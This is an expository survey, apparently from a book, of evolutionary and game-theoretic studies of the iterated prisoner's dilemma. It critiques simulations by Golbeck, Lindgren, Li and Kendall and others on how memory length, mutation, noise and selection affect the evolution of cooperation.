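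Their measure of performance was the percentage of opponents that a strategy outscored, with a tie counted as a loss. Always defecting is the best possible strategy by this measure, while tit for tat, which never outscores its opponent, would get zero. A strategy can therefore be robust in this sense without being good at establishing cooperation.

### When a score looks like cooperation

Golbeck, in *Evolving Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, let populations evolve for much longer. She hypothesized that they would evolve the ability to defend themselves against defectors and cooperate with cooperators, as tit for tat and Pavlov already can. Each population had twenty players with a memory of three rounds, and every pair played 64 moves. She started with five kinds of population: all tit for tat, all Pavlov, all cooperators, all defectors, and random strategies. She ran several hundred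 simulations of 200,000 generations from each, and reported scores as a percentage of the score for complete mutual cooperation.

All five kinds ended between 80 and 82 percent, not significantly different from the two control populations of unevolved tit for tat and Pavlov. Adding a few defectors or unconditional cooperators made no significant difference. When Golbeck switched selection off, so that the genes changed only by chance, the populations scored 75 percent. She concluded that all the evolved populations had both abilities.

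The figures support a weaker conclusion. Two players who choose by coin toss average 2.25 points a move, or 75 percent of the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so the evolved populations scored only five to seven percentage points better than chance. A population would also score 80 percent if both players cooperated in 70 percent of rounds and both defected in the rest.

Tit for tat is also a poor benchmark here. Golbeck's players each began with a random imaginary history, and two exact tit-for-tat players with random opening moves average 2.25 points, the same as in a very long game with rare errors. She also deliberately added noise to the genes of her control populations. Matching those populations therefore doesn't prove reliable cooperation.

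Her comparison with the populations before evolution is also hard to use, because her text gives the unevolved defectors about 44 percent and her results table gives them 88.

The selection method may be one reason the gains were so small. Golbeck chose parents in proportion to their scores. In the example of two reciprocators among eighteen defectors, this would give each reciprocator only about a tenth more offspring than a defector. Axelrod's rule gives it six times as many matings as a defector. In a population of twenty, chance can easily outweigh an advantage as small as a tenth.

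### When evolution leads to defection

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, identified conditions under which populations evolve defection rather than cooperation. Each player had five genes, which gave its probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. All the probabilities started at 0.5. The players occupied a 32 by 32 grid with opposite edges joined, and in each update every player made one move against each of its eight neighbours.

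After each update, the program removed a fraction of the players at random. It filled each empty square with the offspring of a neighbour, and neighbours with higher accumulated scores were more likely to be chosen. In a "well-mixed" version, any player on the grid could be the parent, but everyone still played only neighbours. The program did not use crossover, and a mutation replaced one of the probabilities with a random number between 0 and 1.

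The researchers ran each setting 80 times for 500,000 updates. With 1 percent of players replaced per update and a mutation rate of 0.5 percent per gene, the populations on the grid settled on a cooperative rule. It cooperated with these probabilities:

| After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

It keeps cooperation going and usually retaliates, but it tends to keep exploiting an opponent who does not resist. At a mutation rate of 5 percent, the populations settled on defection instead. The switch came at about 2.5 percent on the grid and about 1.5 percent in the well-mixed version. Raising the replacement rate could also cause the switch.

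The replacement rate and the mutation rate both affect how well a player can predict its opponents. If the program replaces a fraction r of the players in each update, two neighbours both survive to play again with probability (1 − r)², which is the weight w of the next round. A pair plays about 50 moves on average at r = 1 percent, but only about five at 10 percent. Cooperation has an advantage on the grid because offspring stay near their relatives, but mutation makes those relatives less alike. At a mutation rate of 0.5 percent, about 2 percent of offspring differ from their parent, while at 5 percent more than a fifth do, often drastically. A rule that evolved to cooperate with its own kind is then less likely to meet its own kind.

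The researchers also changed the mutation rate abruptly during a run, from a level that favoured defection to one that favoured cooperation and back. Each time, the populations shifted towards the behaviour that the new rate favoured, which is stronger evidence that the rate causes the change than a comparison of separate runs.

These results seem to conflict with Axelrod's, since his strings averaged half a mutation each, about four times the level at which cooperation broke down on the grid. But his strategies were deterministic and remembered three rounds. Iliopoulos and colleagues found that populations with a two-round memory could tolerate more mutations per string, and those with a three-round memory more still. Allowing only deterministic rules also raised the limit, to about 10 percent per gene.

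### Selecting whole groups

In the experiments described so far, each strategy reproduced according to its own score. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2011), Ladley, Wilkinson and Young compared this with selecting whole groups, as a model of individual and team bonuses. They divided 64 players into eight groups, and every pair within a group played 200 rounds. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Each strategy remembered its opponent's last three moves but not its own.

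Under individual selection, the 32 best players survived, their offspring replaced the rest, and the program then reassigned everyone to groups at random. Under group selection, the four groups with the highest totals survived intact, and their members' offspring formed four new groups.

Suppose all 64 players cooperate unconditionally, and one mutates into a defector. The defector earns 7,000 points, while the seven others in its group earn 5,000 each and the players in the other groups earn 5,600 each. It has the highest score in the population, but its group totals 42,000 points, against 44,800 for every other group, so group selection eliminates it.

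After 1,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, group selection had produced higher average scores. More surprisingly, its best individuals also scored higher than the best under individual selection, because they had more cooperative partners. The two methods also produced different rules. The table gives the percentage of strategies that cooperated after some of the possible histories, with the opponent's oldest move first:

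| Opponent's last three moves | Group selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | 98.9 | 77.6 |
| DCC | 84.1 | 67.0 |
| DDC | 58.0 | 26.4 |
| DDD | 55.5 | 30.8 |
| CCD | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| CDD | 49.8 | 48.0 |

Ladley and colleagues describe the group-selected strategies as nice, provocable and forgiving, like tit for tat. The first row supports "nice". The other two terms are more doubtful, because in a group that always cooperates, no strategy uses its replies to defection. If these genes drift freely, about half the strategies will have a C in each position. Ladley and colleagues use drift to explain the CDD figure, but the group figures for DDD, DDC and CCD are also close to one half. The strategies may look forgiving mainly because nothing selected against forgiveness.

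Cooperation is also closer to being built in here than in Axelrod's runs, because group selection directly rewards a high group total, and mutual cooperation gives the highest total in this game. The authors were not surprised that average scores rose.

### What a cooperative population is evidence of

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not program the strategies to cooperate, and each strategy reproduced according to its own score. The runs that evolved reciprocity therefore show that it can spread among self-interested players from a random start. But the researchers did create conditions in which reciprocity scores well, since pairs met many times and each player could respond to its current opponent's earlier moves. If every game had lasted one move, the same algorithms would have favoured defection.

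Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that cooperation need not be added to mutation and natural selection as a third fundamental principle of evolution, as others had proposed. In their view, cooperation evolves once organisms can sense their environment and base their decisions on it, unless that environment is too unpredictable. Their experiments support this for players who meet repeatedly and remember the last round, but they did not model how organisms come to have lasting partners and a memory of them.

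The form of the chromosome also makes reciprocity easier to find than the number of possible strings suggests. Each of the five patterns that Axelrod identified in his evolved strategies depends on a single gene. One random string in 32 therefore has all five, and a random population of twenty has a 47 percent chance of containing at least one. These strings may still play badly in other situations, but the initial population already contains much of what reciprocity requires.

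A high score at the end of a short run does not show that cooperation is permanent. Axelrod stopped after 50 generations, when his populations had recovered from their early fall, but Hourigan and Eck's populations were still moving in and out of niceness after thousands of generations.

The simulations also do not show that cooperation between real people or animals arose in the same way. Ladley and colleagues say they do not believe that employees go through an evolutionary process. They use the genetic algorithm only to find out which behaviour is stable under each system of rewards.

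## Lindgren's 1991 experiment: letting memory grow

Axelrod fixed the memory of his strategies at three rounds. *Evolutionary phenomena in simple dynamics* (Lindgren, 1992) lets memory length evolve. (The chapter is from the *Artificial Life II* proceedings, which many writers date to 1991.) The population starts with the shortest possible strategies, and mutations can lengthen or shorten them. In *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, his introduction to a reprint of the chapter, the economist W. Brian Arthur singles out two additions to the usual tournament: players sometimes make mistakes, and strategies sometimes "deepen" by taking in more of the past.

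### A string that can double

Each strategy is a string of bits in which 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. Lindgren measured memory in single moves, whereas the memory-n labels used so far refer to rounds. A strategy with a memory of one move looks only at the opponent's last move, one with a memory of two also looks at its own last move, and a memory of four covers two full rounds. The string has one bit for each possible history of remembered moves, so it has 2 bits for a memory of one move, 4 for two, 8 for three and 16 for four.

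The shortest strings have a first bit for the reply to a defection and a second bit for the reply to cooperation. There are four of them:

- 00 always defects.
- 01 is tit for tat.
- 10 does the opposite of what the opponent just did, and is known as anti-tit-for-tat.
- 11 always cooperates.

A four-bit string such as 1001 reads like this:

| Own last move | Opponent's last move | Bit | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
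| D | D | 1 | C |
| D | C | 0 | D |
| C | D | 0 | D |
| C | C | 1 | C |

These are Pavlov's replies. After its own cooperation, it uses the 01 half of the string and plays tit for tat. After its own defection, it uses the 10 half and plays the opposite.

Three kinds of mutation change these strings. A *point mutation* flips one bit. A *duplication* writes the string out twice, so that 01 becomes 0101. The longer string lets the player remember one more move, but both halves give the same replies, so the player still plays tit for tat. A *split* keeps one half of the string, chosen at random.

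Duplication therefore does no immediate harm, and it supplies spare genes. If a point mutation later flips the first bit of 0101, the result is 1101, which is Firm but Fair, the forgiving strategy that defects only after cooperating with a defector. No two-bit string can play that way. In Axelrod's runs, by contrast, every gene was there from the start, so strategies could not evolve to take more of the game's history into account.

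### The population

The model has 1,000 players, and at the start 250 of them use each of the four shortest strings. Everyone plays everyone in an infinitely long game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each move has a 1 percent chance of being flipped. Because of these mistakes, a pair's average score does not depend on how they began, so the strings need no genes for opening moves. The program can also calculate the average exactly from the probabilities of the four outcomes, without playing any rounds.

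Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, include crossover in the standard genetic algorithm. Lindgren's model has none, and it does not pick parents one at a time. It tracks the share of the population that uses each string, and updates it by a growth rule:

new share = old share × (1 + 0.1 × (own score − average score))

The simulation then adds mutants and removes any string with less than one player left. Mutation rates are around one in 100,000 per generation, so in a population of 1,000 a duplication happens about once in a hundred generations.

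In the first generation the four strings score roughly as follows:

| String | Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Always defect | 3.0 |
| 10 | Anti-tit-for-tat | 2.4 |
| 01 | Tit for tat | 2.1 |
| 11 | Always cooperate | 1.5 |

The average is 2.25, so the defectors grow by about 7 percent, from 250 players to 268, and the unconditional cooperators shrink to 232.

### The first standstill

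The defectors' lead depends on strategies they can exploit, which soon become scarce. In a typical run, the population then settles into a long coexistence of tit for tat and anti-tit-for-tat, which lasts because of the payoffs.

When mistakes happen, any pairing of tit for tat and anti-tit-for-tat, including each with itself, goes through all four outcomes equally often in the long run, so both strategies earn an average of 2.25 per round. A defector who enters the population earns about 4.9 against anti-tit-for-tat, which answers defection with cooperation, but only about 1.1 against tit for tat. It does better than the residents only if tit for tat makes up less than about 69 percent of the population. An unconditional cooperator earns almost 3 against tit for tat and almost nothing against anti-tit-for-tat, so it can spread only if tit for tat's share is above about 75 percent.

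When tit for tat's share is between 69 and 75 percent, neither defectors nor cooperators can spread. If the share falls below this range, defectors spread, and because they hurt anti-tit-for-tat more than tit for tat, tit for tat's share rises again. If it goes above the range, cooperators spread, anti-tit-for-tat exploits them, and tit for tat's share falls.

Longer strings break the deadlock. One possible route needs only the mutations described above. Suppose a tit-for-tat string doubles and then mutates into Firm but Fair. In a population with 72 percent tit for tat, this player earns about 2.29, against 2.25 for the residents. Under the growth rule, its numbers rise about 0.4 percent a generation and take almost 200 generations to double. Once Firm but Fair is common, one more flip turns 1101 into 1001, or Pavlov. Two Firm but Fair players average about 2.75 with each other, because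 a mistake can leave them alternating defections for a long time, while Pavlov earns about 2.97 against them. A particular run need not follow this path, but the arithmetic shows why a population can look frozen for thousands of generations until the right string appears, then change quickly because the string's advantage grows as it spreads.

### Why one round of punishment is too little

Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake after only one round of mutual defection, so they average about 2.95 each. But with these payoffs Pavlov does not dominate the population permanently, because a player who always defects averages about 2.98 against it, slightly more than Pavlov players earn against each other.

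With the conventional payoffs, one round of punishment only just fails to deter defection. A player who defects against Pavlov and defects again during the punishment round earns 5 + 1 = 6 over two rounds, the same as 3 + 3 for cooperating. If the temptation payoff were 4.5 instead of 5, a permanent defector would average only about 2.75 against Pavlov, and one round of punishment would deter defection.

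With a temptation of 5, the remedy is to punish for two rounds. A strategy that remembers only the last round cannot do this. After mutual defection, it must either always return to cooperating, which ends the punishment after one round, or always defect, which never ends it. To stop after exactly two rounds, it must tell the first round of mutual defection from the second, which requires remembering both players' moves from the last two rounds, four moves in all.

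Strategies of this kind are the lasting cooperative outcome in Lindgren's model. An example is 1001 0001 0000 0001. If two such players have been cooperating and A defects by mistake in round 2, play continues like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | **D** | D | D | C | C |
| B | C | C | D | D | C | C |

A also defects during its own punishment, which prevents the alternating defections of tit for tat. The two players lose an average of 4.5 points each per mistake, so they earn about 2.9 a round. A player who defects deliberately gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. A player who always defects meets cooperation only every third round and averages about 2.3.

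Only seven of the sixteen bits matter for this sequence, so 512 different strings respond to a single mistake in the same way. The other nine bits matter against other opponents. In the example string, some of them make the player keep defecting against someone who never retaliates. The player therefore profits from unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from spreading in a noisy population the way they did among Hourigan and Eck's nice automata.

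Despite its length, this solution is close to Pavlov. Doubling Pavlov's string twice gives 1001 1001 1001 1001, and flipping the fifth and ninth bits is enough to make it punish for two rounds. *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the error-correcting type of strategy to Lindgren's chapter and notes that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied it in 1993 under the name Pavlov.

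### Stasis and collapse

Between the first standstill and the strategies that punish for two rounds, the population passes through more stable periods and sudden upheavals, in which longer strings replace the dominant ones. Biologists call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*. Which mutants arise, and in what order, is random, so runs differ in how long each period lasts and in whether and when they reach the strategies that punish for two rounds.

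Shannon (1998), in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, found punctuated equilibria across a wide range of parameters. The equilibria did not appear in control experiments without adaptation, including one where strings changed only by genetic drift. The jumps therefore come from selection, not just from accumulated random changes.

The last stable period might not go on forever. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a theoretical result that for every equilibrium, some sequence of mutants would destabilise it, so populations with unlimited strategies keep moving between different levels of cooperation. Such a sequence can begin with drift in unused replies, as in Hourigan and Eck's populations, but mistakes bring those replies into use. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma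 game*, a pure strategy (one that does not randomise) can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of erring and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Lindgren's final strategies fit this general idea, but the long stable period in his simulation is evidence only about the mutants that appeared in it.

### Why memory pays only when players make mistakes

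Without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and earn 3 points a round, and a longer memory can't improve on that. Their games never include a defection, so they have no reason to distinguish between histories that contain one. With a 1 percent chance of error, the same pair averages 2.25 points a round. A strategy that can tell a mistake from a deliberate defection can recover some of the lost 0.75 points, and strategies that punish a defection for two rounds recover most of it.

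In *A Cybernetic Perspective on the Role of Noise*, Seth (1999) used a related model to evolve populations of 30 strategies with Lindgren's three mutations and also crossover, which Lindgren did not use. Memory began at one round and could grow to six. In the first version of the model, every strategy had to play every other. Over ten runs of 10,000 generations without noise, memory stayed at one round or fell to zero. When noise flipped 1 percent of moves, memory often grew.

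But it grew just as much when Seth left the moves alone and replaced 1 percent of the payoffs with random ones, although no strategy can guard against a random payoff. He then let the strings lengthen as before but allowed the players to use only one round of memory, and the strings still lengthened. The extra genes could not have helped any player, so the growth was a by-product of noise, which seemed to let the population drift more freely among possible strings. These populations also mostly defected, with cooperation averaging about 14 percent.

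In the second version, players could choose and refuse partners, and longer strings received a small fitness penalty. Cooperation was now stable at about 86 percent. Flipped moves still made memory grow, but random payoffs no longer had a significant effect. When Seth again restricted the players to one round of usable memory, the growth disappeared.

A longer string at the end of a run does not by itself prove that memory was an advantage. Lindgren's populations began with the shortest strings, so random changes alone could have made them longer. The two-round punishment is better evidence, because it is impossible with less memory and the strategies that use it earn more than those they replace.

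### What the model leaves out

Lindgren's model does not penalize longer memory. A newly doubled string plays exactly as its parent did and earns the same score, so it can persist until a useful mutation comes along. If each remembered move lowered the score even slightly, a single doubled copy would score below its parent, its share of the population would fall below one player, and it would die out. Longer memory would then have to arise together with its first useful change, or in a population large enough to keep some slightly inferior strings. Seth's second version shows that memory can still grow under a small penalty, though its players could also choose their partners.

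The strategies are also deterministic, so the code cannot represent generous tit for tat, which forgives with a certain probability. A longer memory was therefore the only available way to forgive without being exploited. All the mistakes are errors in carrying out a move, which both players then see correctly. If one player misread the other's move, their records of the round would differ, and a strategy that relies on both players recognising the same mistake would be harder to carry out.

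In a later chapter, *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models*, Lindgren varied several of these assumptions, including the kind of error, the payoffs and how the program represents strategies. He also placed the players in space. One variant used a game with a known last round, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Evolution usually avoided that outcome when the players had locations in space.

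## What a longer memory changes: later tests

In Lindgren's populations, longer memories spread because they let players recover from mistakes without being easy to exploit. Two later papers reach different but compatible conclusions about memory because they consider different opponents. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gains a player nothing against a single fixed opponent who remembers only the last round. Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, concluded that longer-memory strategies outperform shorter ones when a strategy may meet any opponent.

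### Why one opponent's short memory limits both players

Suppose X remembers only the last round and Y remembers more. Press and Dyson's argument has four steps:

1. Payoffs depend only on the two moves in each round. Over a long game, both scores therefore depend only on how often each of the four outcomes occurs.
2. X's next move depends only on the last outcome. Anyone who knows that outcome learns nothing more about X's next move from older rounds.
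3. Y's next move may depend on older rounds. But the frequencies of the four outcomes depend only on how often Y cooperates after each last-round outcome, averaged over the older histories that led to it.
4. A memory-one player who cooperates with these four average probabilities therefore produces the same frequencies, and both players get the same scores as before.

For example, let X cooperate with probability 3/4 after Y cooperates and 1/4 after Y defects. Y plays tit for two tats, which has to remember two rounds. In a long game the outcomes occur with these frequencies, with Y's move first:

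| CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

Y averages 2.25 points and X averages 3.25. Y's reply to a CD round depends on whether X also defected in the round before. In this game, Y cooperates after 80 percent of CD rounds. A memory-one player in Y's place would produce exactly the same frequencies and scores if it cooperated whenever X had just cooperated, cooperated with probability 4/5 after CD, and defected after DD.

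So for any strategy with a longer memory, some memory-one strategy can earn the same score against X. The best reply in this example alternates between cooperation and defection and earns 2.375. To play it, Y needs to remember only its own last move.

Press and Dyson needed this result because they had found memory-one strategies that force an unequal split. One of them cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. A player using it always has an average gain above 1 point that is three times the opponent's. If the opponent cooperates fully, the opponent gets about 1.91 points and the player using the strategy gets about 3.73. By the argument above, an opponent who studies the last 1,000 moves cannot change this ratio either.

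The theorem assumes that X never changes strategy and that the game is very long. It also doesn't specify which memory-one strategy Y should use. To find the averages in step 3, Y has to play or simulate the game long enough to see which older histories come up. These averages depend on the opponent. Against a player who tosses a coin for every move, tit for two tats cooperates after CD two thirds of the time instead of four fifths, so a different memory-one strategy would have to replace it.

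### One opponent or many

That last point matters when a strategy must use a single rule against several opponents. Suppose a player meets always cooperate, tit for tat and always defect in long games without noise. The highest possible averages against them are 5, 3 and 1 points per round, respectively. A memory-one strategy can earn the maximum against any one of these opponents if it faces only that opponent.

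No deterministic memory-one strategy can get the best possible long-run score against all three of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. To get 5 points a round from always cooperate while still cooperating after CC, it has to open with D and keep defecting as long as the opponent cooperates. Tit for tat then starts defecting too, and a player who remembers only the last round can't distinguish it from always defect. If the player keeps defecting, it gets only 1 point a round from tit for tat. If it cooperates after mutual defection, it averages less than 1 against always defect.

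A two-round memory solves the problem. The player defects twice and then looks at the opponent's two moves. CC means always cooperate, CD means tit for tat and DD means always defect. It can then keep defecting against the first and the last, and make peace with tit for tat by cooperating:

| Opponent | Two-round memory | Best deterministic memory-one strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 5 |
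| Tit for tat | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 |

(A memory-one player that randomises can come close to 5, 3 and 1 by very occasionally offering cooperation after mutual defection, but it needs a much longer game.) Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, also found that limited memory hurt optimised memory-one strategies when they faced several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memories could outperform them.

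Li and Kendall's theory covers the general case. They call a strategy a *counter strategy* against an opponent, usually known in game theory as a best reply, if no other strategy earns more against that opponent. Always defect, for instance, is a counter strategy against always cooperate. They judge a strategy by whether it is a counter strategy against itself, so that no mutant can earn more against it than its own copies do, and by how likely it is to be a counter strategy against an arbitrary opponent.

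They first prove that every strategy with a limited memory is not a counter strategy against some opponent whose memory is one round longer. The opponent they construct cooperates until one particular sequence of moves occurs, then defects forever. They choose the sequence so that the strategy's usual reply completes it. A player who replied differently at that point would have kept the opponent's cooperation.

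Their main result is that the best strategies with a longer memory are the best reply to a larger share of opponents than the best strategies with a shorter one. They cannot be worse, because a player with a long memory can always ignore part of it. The theorem is that they are strictly better, but the published proof has a gap. It relies on a lemma that the best reply to an opponent with a memory of L rounds ends up repeating a cycle of at most L moves. The lemma fails for a memory-one opponent that cooperates only after a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated. The best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which earns 0 and 5 in turn, and that cycle has two moves, not one. The conclusion may still hold with a corrected count. Even then, it would cover only how often a strategy is exactly the best reply, not how many points it loses the rest of the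 time.

To illustrate the theory, Li and Kendall designed a strategy called MEM2. It plays tit for tat for two rounds, then chooses how to play the next two rounds by looking at the last two:

- After two rounds of mutual cooperation, it plays tit for tat.
- If each player has exploited the other once, it plays tit for two tats.
- After anything else, it defects twice.
- Once it has chosen to defect in this way two times, it defects for the rest of the game.

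In a round robin of 19 strategies with games of 50 moves on average, MEM2 scored 3.045 points a move. Grim came second with 2.799, tit for tat scored 2.668, and Pavlov scored 2.362. MEM2 also did best when Li and Kendall drew between 5 and 10 of the 19 strategies at random and let their shares of the population evolve for 100 generations. They repeated this 50,000 times for each number of strategies drawn.

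This is weaker evidence for two-round memory than it looks, because the last rule requires a count that covers the whole game, so MEM2 is not strictly a memory-two strategy. MEM2 also handles mistakes unreliably. If one of two MEM2 players defects by accident in the first round of a pair, the other retaliates in the second, and both then switch to tit for two tats and cooperate. If the accident comes in the second round, both players defect for the next two rounds, which leads them to choose defection again, and they never cooperate after that. Li and Kendall warn that their theorems may not hold with noise.

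### Recognising one's own kind

Memory can also let strategies identify their own copies. Suppose a strategy opens with a fixed sequence of moves and then cooperates only with opponents who played the same sequence. An opponent who moves at random passes a one-move test half the time but a five-move test only once in 32 games. The sequence has to contain a defection, because otherwise every nice strategy would pass. As a result, the copies lose a few points at the start of each game. A strategy with a short memory forgets the sequence as the game goes on. Some of the evolved lookup tables discussed later keep the opponent's first moves for this or similar reasons.

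*The Art of War* applies a broader form of this idea to populations. Its strategy infers each opponent's type from the history of play, and can then cooperate with its own type and defect against others. According to the paper's introduction, Adami and Hintze had found that Press and Dyson's strategies were evolutionarily unstable in general but could be effective if they could identify their opponents.

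An advantage of this kind rewards cooperation within a group, so it does not necessarily make the population more cooperative. It lasts only until outsiders evolve to give the same signal.

### Playing every strategy against every other

Some researchers avoided having to choose opponents by including every strategy of a given memory length. Kretz did this in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, without random numbers, for 17 sets of payoffs. After the full round robin, the program removed every strategy that scored below average, recalculated the scores among the rest, and repeated this until one strategy remained or all the remaining ones tied.

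With the conventional payoffs, and with each strategy also playing itself, the results were:

| Own moves remembered | Opponent's moves remembered | Number of strategies | Top scorer in the full field | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | Always defect | Always defect |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | Always defect | Tit for tat and Grim |
| 0 | 2 | 128 | A mostly defecting rule | A mostly defecting rule |
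| 1 | 2 | 8,192 | Mostly defecting rules | 23 rules, including tit for tat |

Adding the player's own last move made the final winners cooperative, but adding a second move by the opponent did not. In the second case, the final winner among the 128 strategies defects first, cooperates once, and from then on cooperates only if the opponent cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round. Two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 2 points. The effect of a longer memory therefore depends on which moves the player remembers.

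The payoffs mattered as much. When Kretz changed them from 5, 3 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, tit for tat was among the final winners of the 128-strategy tournament. Kretz's main conclusion is that anyone who uses the game to model a real situation should check whether the results hold for other payoffs.

Kretz also ran a tournament of strategies that remember the opponent's last three moves but, unlike Axelrod's, not their own. It had 32,768 strategies and about 537 million pairings. Kretz calls the results preliminary. The winners settled after about 10 rounds when strategies remembered one move and about 1,000 when they remembered two. With three, the winners for some payoffs had still not settled after 30,000 rounds, and rounding errors may have affected the results.

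A complete field is impartial, but most of its members are strategies that no person would write and that selection would quickly remove. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, therefore started with all 262,144 deterministic strategies that remember both players' moves for two rounds, and repeatedly removed the one with the lowest score against those left. Always cooperate was removed at step 1,424 and always defect at step 124,910. The 12,944 survivors, about 5 percent, were all nice, and about 94 percent of them retaliated after two defections in a row. Tit for tat and Grim survived, but Pavlov did not, because many two-round strategies could exploit it.

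Baek and Kim then placed the survivors on a 500 by 500 grid and added a 1 percent chance of error. Each player met its four neighbours and copied a randomly chosen neighbour who had scored more. After 24,000 generations, fewer than ten strategies usually remained. Those that spread furthest recovered from errors very efficiently, but on their own they were vulnerable to strategies that defected again at the last step of the recovery.

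A third type, which Baek and Kim called intelligent tit for tat, held these exploiters back. It plays tit for tat until an error occurs, and only then uses its extra memory to return to cooperation. When they removed this type and its close variants from the starting population, cooperation stayed low. The two-round memory was thus valuable even though the players rarely used it.

The program filtered strategies in games without noise, and a strategy it removed could not return, so strategies that would have done well only with noise never reached the grid.

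### Memory as a way to keep cooperation stable

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, started from the requirements that a robust cooperative strategy should keep cooperating with itself, return to cooperation after a mistake, and punish defectors for long enough. These requirements lead to a family they call *all-or-none* strategies, which cooperate if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds and otherwise defect.

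With k = 1 this is Pavlov. With k = 2 it is 1001 0000 0000 1001 in Lindgren's notation, one of the 512 strings that encode two rounds of punishment after a mistake.

The benefit of a larger k is clearest in the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. A player who defects once saves c but then loses b − c in each of the k rounds of punishment, so defecting is unprofitable if c is less than k(b − c). One round of punishment can therefore protect cooperation only if c is less than half of b. The limit rises to two thirds of b with two rounds and three quarters with three.

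In simulations reported in IST Austria's *Evolution of cooperation through longer memory*, cooperation evolved more readily under reasonable conditions when players remembered two rounds instead of one. A longer memory did not increase cooperation when players remembered only how often the others had cooperated, and not when.

Longer memories can also support more forgiving rules. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied players who react only to the opponent's last n moves. They looked for *partner strategies*, which are nice and ensure that the opponent can't earn more than by cooperating fully. In the donation game, a strategy that depends only on how many of those n moves were cooperative is a partner exactly when its probability of cooperating falls by at least c/(nb) for each defection in memory.

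If the benefit b is twice the cost c, a player that remembers one round may cooperate at most half the time after a defection, as generous tit for tat does. A player that remembers two rounds may cooperate up to 75 percent of the time with one defection in memory and 50 percent with two. After a single defection, the one-round player withholds on average half a benefit once and the two-round player withholds a quarter of a benefit twice, so in both cases the opponent loses exactly the c it saved.

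Longer memory doesn't make the punishment any heavier, so its advantage must have another source. Glynatsi and colleagues found that as n, the number of remembered rounds, grows, partner strategies take up a larger share of all possible strategies relative to those that sustain mutual defection. A random mutant is then more likely to land near a partner. In their simulated populations of 100, more memory led to more cooperation, but the effect was much weaker when players could only count the other player's past cooperative moves. The evolved two-round strategies also punished a defection in the last round more than one in the round before.

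*Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* reports, in a related finding, that longer memories give players in games with more than two players more robust cooperative strategies, and that these longer memories evolve more easily in small groups.

These results are consistent with Press and Dyson. The partner strategies of Glynatsi and colleagues remain partner strategies even if the opponent has a longer memory. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) proved in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* that in *additive* games a player can even remember less than the opponent. If the opponent reacts to the player's last n moves, the player has a best reply that depends only on its own last n − 1 moves. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and another that depends on the other's move. The donation game is additive, but the prisoner's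 dilemma with the conventional payoffs is not.

In the earlier example, X reacts to one move, so Y should need no memory if the game is additive, as it is when the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. Always cooperating then earns Y 2.25 points, always defecting earns 1.75, and alternating earns 2, exactly halfway between them. With the conventional temptation payoff of 5, always cooperating still earns 2.25 but alternating earns 2.375, so Y needs to remember its own last move.

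### A larger space is harder to search

These results concern strategies that players have already found, but a longer memory also gives players many more strategies to search through. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* that this can outweigh the benefits. They compared memory-one players with *reactive* players, who remember only the opponent's last move, and *unconditional* players, who remember nothing and cooperate with a fixed probability.

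Two players met in a very long donation game. At each step, one of them drew a random new strategy of its own type and was more likely to adopt it if it paid more. Averaged over a billion steps, with b = 1, c = 0.6 and fairly weak selection, the players in the rows earned these payoffs:

| | Against memory-one | Against reactive | Against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory-one** | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
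| **Reactive** | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| **Unconditional** | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

Two memory-one players earn more together than two reactive players. But in a population of memory-one players, a reactive player earns 0.184 while the memory-one players earn 0.154 from each other, so reactive players spread and everyone ends up earning 0.140. Schmid and colleagues call this a *memory dilemma*. Memory-one players can persist only when the cost of cooperation is low and selection is strong. At c = 0.2 with stronger selection, for example, a reactive player still outscores a memory-one opponent by 0.402 to 0.377, but two memory-one players earn 0.478 each.

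This is probably because players do better with a strategy that almost always defects when cooperation is a disadvantage, and such a strategy is harder to find with more probabilities to set. If each probability is a random number between 0 and 1, an unconditional player has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing a strategy that cooperates at most 10 percent of the time. A reactive player has to draw two such low numbers, a 1 in 100 chance, and a memory-one player has to draw four, a 1 in 10,000 chance.

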